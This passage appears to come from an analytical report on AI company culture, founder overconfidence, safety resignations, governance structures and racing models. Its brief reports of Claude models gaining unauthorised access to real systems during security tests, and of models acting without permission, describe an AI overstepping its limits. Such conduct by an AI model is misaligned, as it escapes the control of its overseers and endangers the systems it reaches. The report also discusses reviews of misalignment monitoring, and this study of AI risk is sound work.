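Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, both signed the letter. Coxon resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Huxiu reports that the job at first felt to him much like other mathematical research, and that he left philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he quit, he was frightened of what the next models might be able to do.

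In a series of posts, Coxon wrote that neither company he had worked for was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon said people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, though he feared that competition would lead it to. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pushing ahead.

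Hubinger answered the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed in his job. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

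Since Coxon's own estimate was 10%, the man who stayed was, if anything, slightly more worried than the man who left. They mainly disagreed about what a worried person should do. So a resignation is poor evidence that someone sees more danger than their colleagues.

In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on major launches, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit. He called the company's culture "broken". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company rushes from launch to launch without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, whose layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and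 making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson's criticism gives little support to the theory that OpenAI selects for unusually hopeful people. He described conscientious staff working in a badly designed system. If he is right, replacing them with more worried people would not fix the problem unless the new staff also changed how OpenAI prepares its launches.

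The safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Most of OpenAI's staff must therefore have joined after ChatGPT made it famous. Whatever attracted them has probably shaped the company's culture more than all the resignations over safety have.

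Not all departures are voluntary. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It isn't known whether the dismissals were related to Robinson's resignation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that dismisses researchers in this way is removing critics or just enforcing ordinary rules.

### How departures change the average view

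A small example shows how much departures could matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Of these, 200 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and the other 800 put it at 5%. The average is 10%. If a share *f* of the staff leaves, the average among those who remain falls by:

*f* / (1 − *f*) × (*L* − *A*),

where *L* is the average estimate among the leavers and *A* is the original average among all staff. If 100 of the worried employees leave, *f* is 0.1 and the average falls by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind.

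| What happens | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 10% |
| 10 worried employees leave | 9.8% |
| 100 worried employees leave | 7.8% |
| 100 worried employees leave, and the company replaces them with people who say 5% | 7.5% |
| Nobody leaves, and the company hires 1,000 people who say 5% | 7.5% |
| 100 worried employees leave, and the company hires 1,000 people who average 15% | 11.6% |

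A few resignations hardly change how worried a company's staff are on average, even if they make headlines. Hiring matters more in a fast-growing company. Doubling the staff by hiring only unworried people halves the share of employees who are worried, as would replacing half of the worried employees with unworried ones.

Departures matter more in small groups. Suppose that in a leadership team of ten, two members put the risk at 30% and eight put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If the two more worried members resign, the average falls to 5%, and nobody is left to argue for the higher figure.

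An employee's move between companies can lower the average risk estimate at both. Suppose the average is 10% at one company and 25% at another, and someone whose estimate is 20% moves from the first to the second. Both averages fall because the mover was more worried than their old colleagues and is less worried than their new ones, but the average across the two companies combined stays the same.

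The example assumes that people who leave are more worried than those who stay, which may not be true. If the average at Anthropic was above 10%, Coxon's departure raised it very slightly.

### Whether to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded employees should leave the leading AI companies. In an open letter to researchers on 8 October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's argument that it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally.

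Bengio offered his own experience as a warning. For years he had played down the danger, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue the work he loved. This is a different route to complacency from Schneider's. A company can hire worried people and keep all of them, and they can still become less worried if working there gives them a reason to believe the work is safe. An outsider who looked only at hiring and resignations would not see this change.

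Staff may also stay without becoming any more hopeful. Bengio quotes Coxon, who describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, where people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part as safe as possible. If this is common, the people who stay are often fatalists rather than optimists. The company might behave much as it would if its staff were overconfident, but a better estimate of the danger wouldn't change their minds, because they already think the danger is high.

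Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, mainly access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. Another reason is that the company might replace a worried employee with someone less careful. But this argument weakens the case for staying as well as the case for leaving. If Anthropic can easily replace both Coxon and Hubinger, Coxon's resignation barely slows its models down and Hubinger's presence barely makes them safer.

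The employee's job also matters. Coxon's work made models more capable, so a worried person in his job does some good by stopping. Hubinger's work is meant to make them safer, so the same worry is a reason for him to continue, unless Bengio is right that safety research mostly helps the companies release products. At least one recent case counts against Bengio's view. Constantin reports that, in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, which needed staff to run them.

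A person's credibility is harder to replace. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024, according to paddo. Coxon showed that he was serious by leaving and giving up his shares. But Hubinger's reply was also striking because he still worked at Anthropic, so people can be heard without resigning, though they need an employer that tolerates what they say.

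Bengio's call would have the most effect if many people answered it together. In the worked example, if ten worried employees leave, the company continues as before and the remaining staff are slightly less worried on average. If all 200 leave in the same month, the company loses a fifth of its workforce and may have to delay its next model, but the remaining staff would put the danger at 5% on average, half the original figure. An employee deciding alone has to guess which outcome is more likely.

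Bengio would gain recruits if people accepted his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

### When companies select for worry

Schneider's model predicts that staff will become more alike, but not that they will become more hopeful. A company famous for its concern about AI could attract worried people and lose relaxed ones. An Anthropic research team leader wrote, in a thread that Nolan quotes, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, although the names at the top of the letter fit it. Senior staff may be more concerned because they joined early, when concern about safety was the main reason to join, or because they see more of what the models can do.

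But among people who think AI is dangerous, those who believe Anthropic can make it safer are probably more likely to apply than those who believe nobody should build it. The staff could therefore disagree widely about the danger and still nearly all agree that the company does more good than harm. If they are wrong, selection has produced overplacement, a mistaken belief that they are better than their rivals, in a workforce that is unusually frightened of AI. This explanation fits Coxon's description of his colleagues better than the idea that they can't see the danger.

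It is unclear whether employees who worry about safety slow development down. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to growing concern among researchers, paused some training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. If Amodei's account is right, candidates who choose an employer for its safety practices also give other companies a reason to copy those practices.

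Worried employees may also make a company look more responsible than it is. Huxiu reports that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss its models' morals but wouldn't explain how their views would affect its decisions. One of them wondered whether the company just wanted a religious endorsement. A safety researcher could similarly wonder whether the company just wants their endorsement. Some former employees told *New York Magazine* that leaders listened carefully and promised to change but didn't.

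The companies could endorse *Pacing the Frontier* without giving up much immediately, because it asks a government to prepare for a slowdown that may never happen. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month after the letter came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan reports. This was consistent with the letter, whose signatories were worried but had said that no company would slow down alone.

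Soares thinks the signatories played down the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he objects to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thinks presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" means something milder to the public than to the signatories. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague in places but thinks this was right, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. A blunter letter would have told the public more about what people like Hubinger believe, but it might have lost their employers' support.

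## How a founder's confidence affects the attention a company gives to danger

The effect of a founder's confidence depends partly on who holds power. Leaders can overrule worried employees who want the company to be more careful, but a confident founder can't make it careless if someone else can overrule the founder. The confidence also has to change something the company does, such as how long it tests a model or how many people it assigns to safety.

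### Who can overrule a founder

Burkhard and colleagues' meta-analysis found that overconfident chief executives generally had more effect where they had more managerial discretion. Founders of AI companies differ in how much discretion they formally have, and this can differ from how much they have in practice.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recalls that the directors fired him on a Friday and rehired him within the week. Before he returned, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the board would still have had legal control of the company, but few staff to run it.

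The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of underrating the danger. But a later board that wanted to stop him over safety would have to expect a similar employee revolt. If founders attract people who share their hopes, the employees with the most power to restrain a founder are also the ones most likely to back him.

Anthropic's founders designed a more elaborate arrangement, which the company set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders if the founders agree.

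Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six founders to decide how the share is voted. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

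A vote among seven founders gives some protection against one person's overconfidence. If each founder independently had a 30% chance of misjudging some danger, a majority would misjudge it about 13% of the time. But these seven left OpenAI together because they wanted to build AI in a similar way, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the protection.

The trust is the stronger check, since a board can dismiss a chief executive. Its four trustees are the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who teaches at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look suited to governance but not to AI safety. They could probably spot a reckless business decision, but might have to rely on the company's own researchers to judge whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz also reads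 the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's rules permit roughly what happened at OpenAI through a revolt.

Founder control makes founders' beliefs matter more, and it can protect caution as well as confidence. For example, investors who wanted Anthropic to move faster couldn't vote out founders who wanted to slow down.

### Growing used to risk

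People can also neglect a danger they acknowledge, because they have lived with it for a long time. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is at least 10,000 times the risk that bridge engineers allow in Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* gives a less familiar example from medicine. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. In the 1980s anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold. Hyman and Silver, whom Soares and Yudkowsky quote, say researchers had already studied anaesthesia safety extensively, so the earlier problem wasn't a lack of information. Anaesthetists had a good record compared with the rest of medicine, so they probably saw each death as an unpreventable tragedy.

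Either comparison may be unfair to AI. Bridge engineers calculate risk from measurements and a long record of failures, whereas an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is mostly a hunch. Someone who casually says "20%" may not believe it the way an engineer believes a load calculation. Soares and Yudkowsky object to building AI based on hunches, but they are then criticizing developers for not knowing the risk, rather than for knowingly accepting a 20% risk.

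New technologies also start out more dangerous than mature ones. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice then developed better precautions. Nobody would have expected Valier's engine to be as safe as a bridge. But he mostly endangered himself, and other people survived to learn from the accident.

The anaesthesia comparison avoids a possible objection to the bridge standard, which is that no AI developer could meet it, so applying it would amount to a ban and give up all the benefits. Surgeons needed anaesthesia and patients gained a great deal from it, but the death rate was still a hundred times higher than it had to be. Even a person who is sure that AI is worth building should therefore ask whether its builders have settled for too much risk.

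The anaesthetists made the mistake of choosing a flattering comparison, and AI companies may do the same when they measure themselves against one another. Amodei's "Race to the Top" encourages companies to match the most responsible among them, but that company might still be far from safe. Writing about Amodei's second pacing essay, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate".

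Some of Anthropic's conduct in 2026 looks like habituation. In July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were meant to be cut off from the internet, but a contractor had set up the test environment wrongly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to the company's own operational security and to two flaws in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It adds that the company had already described both flaws in reports published with earlier models. Anthropic's staff therefore knew about the flaws and carried on.

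A more charitable reading is that the company judged the flaws to be minor, told the public about them, and, when the flaws caused trouble, changed its practices within a month. Choosing between these readings is hard without knowing how the staff discussed the flaws before July.

People can get used to danger without an overconfident founder. Anaesthetists had no founder, yet the whole profession got used to patients dying. If AI researchers have grown used to danger in the same way, a new chief executive from the same field probably would have too. Standards that everyone had to follow, regardless of temperament, helped the anaesthetists.

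### Allowing too little time

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when you know that similar projects overran. Soares and Yudkowsky think that AI leaders show it when they treat controlling superintelligence as a problem with a promising solution and no unexpected difficulties. OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving that problem within four years is a likely example, since the company dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

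Delays in safety work become dangerous if they are longer than delays in building powerful models. Companies underestimate how long the models will take too, which gives safety researchers extra time. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in a 2025 profile of Amodei that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fallen behind schedule on their largest models. But suppose a company expects to have both a very powerful model and a way to control it in four years. If the model takes five years and the control method takes eight, then for three years the company will be able to build something it can't control.

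Safety work might well overrun by more than capabilities work, because researchers find it harder to tell whether a method of control is good enough than whether a model has become better at coding. When people don't know how much work is left, they can more easily be optimistic about it.

Anthropic provides at least one counterexample. In February 2026 it set out to automate attacks on its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, with the aim of finding weaknesses at least as well as hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of finishing by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, 87 days early, in about 72% of the time it had allowed. The company assessed its own work, and this was an engineering task with a clear end point, but the result means that Anthropic's planners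 aren't wildly optimistic about all safety work.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The Bloomberg Businessweek profile also gives the clearest account of a founder deciding how much time to spend on safety. In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Competitors were rushing to release their own models. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

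Some of the staff who test models for such dangers were at a conference in Santa Cruz. They set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to work through the night to finish within 72 hours and keep to the schedule. Amodei says he told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They took almost a week and decided that the model was below the level at which company policy required stronger safeguards. The company released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

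In this case the staff offered to rush and the founder slowed them down, which is the reverse of what the overconfidence explanation would predict. An overconfident founder could have accepted their offer. However, the account of what Amodei said comes from Amodei himself, and the delay was only a matter of days. The concern also came up worryingly late. If the schedule had left time for problems, nobody would have needed to offer to go without sleep. This may be a small example of the planning fallacy at a company that takes testing seriously.

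### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The computing power an AI company gives to safety research is a good measure of its attention to danger, because computing power is always scarce. When OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had left, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

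The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, however much the company added later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 1.25% by the end of the four years.

OpenAI's leaders may have neglected the team because they thought superintelligence would be easy to control, but commercial pressure could also explain it. ChatGPT had become enormously popular, and any chip the team used couldn't serve customers or train the next product. A chief executive with the same customers who worried about the danger might have broken the promise too. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who took the danger seriously, jointly led the team and couldn't get it the resources.

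### What outside reviewers found

Companies can also spend a lot on safety and still be too sure of the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a long assessment of the company's models, concluded that they were "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden tendency to act against their developers' intentions across many situations. The company listed several ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

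Researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July, but their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, not that Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

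METR mostly found what is called overprecision in founders. Anthropic's estimate of the risk was about right, but the company was more certain of it than its evidence justified. This problem will become more serious as models improve, because their limited abilities are the only safeguard that weakens with every new model.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight, and they based it entirely on the version of the report Anthropic used internally. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic's decision to invite them suggests that it wasn't trying to hide from criticism.

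A second review, published in November with much more access to the company's data, covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. Anthropic has since said that it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its models had improved in the meantime, so the company may have been right in July, but a warning threshold isn't much use if outsiders notice a crossing before the company does.

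### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Amodei wrote in his first pacing essay that he had recently become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, so he was responding to evidence.

Amodei acted in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also found and fixed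 more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The new transfers are about 2% of Anthropic's employees but a larger share of its technical staff. The seniority of some of them matters more than their number, because moving a leading capabilities researcher to safety slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work.

The delay may not have been real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this if it were true. Outsiders can't check, but it would be odd for Anthropic to have transferred staff just for show.

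Even a real delay may change little. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the group's model gives a slightly low figure. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. It finds that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

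| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

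These figures all depend on one group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also assume that developers keep to the waits the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates even the law he wants would add only about a third of a year.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thought the only safe thing was to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

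METR gives some support to this view. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would still advance almost 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before, even if all of that progress stopped for six weeks.

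However, the number of days by which the delay postpones superintelligence is a poor measure of how much attention Anthropic was paying to danger. Amodei delayed the model so that his staff could protect and align it better, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay also gave up nearly half of it. A company can therefore make a large sacrifice that hardly affects when the technology arrives, so the small effect doesn't show that its leader doesn't care.

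Anthropic's investors didn't seem upset by the announcement. Its shares, which had started trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% that day, though there may have been other reasons. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic then did more alone than he had expected from what it told investors.

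### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

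The proposal would restrict OpenAI only if its rivals accepted the same limits, so Altman and Brockman gave up nothing by making it. That makes it weaker evidence of concern than a delay a company imposes on itself. Still, it would be odd for them to ask for such limits if they were sure that superintelligence would be easy to control.

### Why confidence makes slowing down look expensive

A founder can be alarmed about AI and still refuse to slow down because he overrates his own company. Suppose *p* is the chance that his company leads the field, *s* is the chance that things go well if it does, and *t* is the chance that they go well if a rival leads. The overall chance of a good outcome is:

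*t* + *p* × (*s* − *t*).

If the company slows down, its chance of leading falls to *q*, but the extra care raises *s*. Slowing down is worth it only if the rise in *s* is greater than:

(*s* − *t*) × (*p* / *q* − 1).

In a comment on the same LessWrong post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic's leaders might see an 80% chance of success if they build powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. If slowing down would cut the company's chance of leading from 50% to 40%, the founder should do it only if it makes the company's own AI more than 5 percentage points safer. If the company's real advantage over its rivals is 4 points rather than 20, the threshold falls to 1 point. A founder who believed the advantage was 20 points would therefore reject a slowdown that made the company's AI 3 points safer, even though that slowdown would also make the world safer.

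Overplacement can therefore lead directly to carelessness, even in a founder who is frightened of the technology. This also lets us infer something about founders' beliefs from what they do. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the danger below 1% if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first. If he did, and thought that a rival had a 60% chance of success, then extra care could raise the chance of success by at most 1 percentage point, while falling behind could lower it by 39. He should then almost never slow down alone. Since he did, he probably doesn't think that Anthropic is that safe, unless he expected the delay to barely reduce its lead.

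The calculations leave out money and Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions, although such copying would raise *t*. A founder who strongly believed this would happen could slow down even if he had a very high opinion of his company.

### Telling confidence from commercial pressure

An overconfident leader and a leader under commercial pressure can both cut a week of testing. They should behave differently, though, when a test would take little time or money. The leader under pressure knows that the test matters and will run it, while the overconfident leader is sure that the model is safe and won't see a reason to test it.

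In a joint slowdown, every company waits equally long, so none loses its place by being cautious. Leaders who feel trapped by competition should welcome this, as should those who merely think they are safer than their rivals, since their chance of leading wouldn't fall. Those who think the problem is nearly solved should see little reason to wait. Parekh reports that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. This counts against the idea that they see no danger, but they gave up nothing by agreeing in public. A better test will be whether they accept rules that outsiders can enforce.

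Whether a company takes easy precautions is also evidence of what its leaders believe. Checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet takes very little effort compared with delaying a model, yet Anthropic failed to make sure of it before July. Competition doesn't fully explain that, though people in a hurry do make careless mistakes. OpenAI's safety team failed to get the chips it asked for, but those were extremely expensive, so that failure is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believed.

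The best evidence would be records of what leaders said when they turned down a precaution. Saying there was no time for it would suggest pressure, while saying it wasn't needed would suggest confidence. Such records are available for OpenAI's early years only because the founders ended up in court. The outside evaluators that Anthropic now allows inside the company could look for similar records without a lawsuit, if they were free to publish what they found.

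## Competition and money as rival explanations

Developers who judge the danger of AI correctly could still race to build it. Economists and philosophers have written several mathematical models of such a race. In these models, nobody is overconfident, but developers cut back on safety because each would be worse off if it were more careful than the others.

### Racing with accurate beliefs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

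A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

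*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
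| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Every team here knows exactly how much danger it is creating. Five bitter rivals still cause a disaster most of the time.

Founders' psychology could enter this model through enmity. OpenAI's founders showed high enmity when they worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, because they feared what a rival would do with a working AI. Someone can have that fear without being optimistic. If they thought worse of Hassabis than he deserved, the mistake would have made them less careful, just as overconfidence would.

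The finding that the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities is less secure. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager point out that the slightest lead guarantees victory in the earlier model. If luck also matters, this knowledge often makes the race safer, because teams that know they are far apart in capability compete less.

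*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms with limited resources each choose how much to spend on speed and how much on safety. The first to reach AGI gains a great deal, but the AGI may cause a catastrophe that harms every firm. When there are more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

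Above a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though the expected payoff from reaching it is negative. Suppose that being first is worth 10 to a firm, a disaster means a loss of 100, and whoever builds AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. The expected value of being first is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it first, the firm faces the same chance of disaster and wins nothing, for an expected value of −15, so it is better off racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that firms would continue "because other firms are racing."

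*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using different mathematics, the theory of when to make an irreversible investment. It calls the conditions under which firms invest at an expected loss the "suicide region".

### When the boldest developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives more weight to who the developers are. In its model, two or more players each choose how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe in which every player loses 1. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, which some players value more than others do. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology raised to a power, *α*. A player whose technology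 is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time when *α* is 3 and 95% of the time when *α* is 30.

In Polborn's model, players all choose the same restrictions in any stable outcome where they don't randomise. A player stricter than the loosest rival would face the same risk of catastrophe but have less chance of winning, so it would relax its restrictions. How loose they all become depends only on the player who values winning most.

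Suppose that the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how far players loosen their restrictions, and that each considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. If *α* is 3, the safest stable outcome has about a 7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4% with five. If *α* is 30, the chance with two players is 42%. So if a small lead is decisive, people who fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win may still accept a large risk of one.

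Now suppose that one of the five players values winning five times as much as the others do, and *α* is 3. The risk rises from about 4% to about 18%. Replacing that player with someone like the other four would bring it back to about 4%, but making any of the others more cautious would not change the risk.

The players in this model differ in their preferences, but a founder who underrates the danger would behave much like one who badly wants to win. Competition and overconfidence could therefore work together. One overconfident founder loosens restrictions, and rivals follow reluctantly, even though they judge the danger accurately. As in the unilateralist's curse, the boldest person sets the risk for everyone, but here the others join in. Overconfidence would then matter even if most leaders were well calibrated.

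The models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. They do in the Chicago model, and mostly do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Polborn's model, the danger is usually greatest with two players, because a small advantage is less likely to win against many competitors, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills. Polborn also co-wrote the Chicago paper, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival camps of economists. In all three models, accurate beliefs do not protect against catastrophe once there is a competitor.

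### When self-interest produces restraint

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about profit. Each can change its speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. As the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely.

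If developing AI faster than safety research carries little risk, two competing firms will race. If the risk is high, they can both slow down to match safety research without a government making them. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Secrecy about new models makes it harder to slow down together, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices.

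Self-interested firms will accept a lot of danger before they slow down. Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 6% a year if they both raced and by 2% if they both slowed down to keep pace with safety research. Slowing down together is better for them only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 4% each year. If both knew the risk was 3% a year, they would prefer to race, even though that adds up to about a 26% chance of disaster over a decade.

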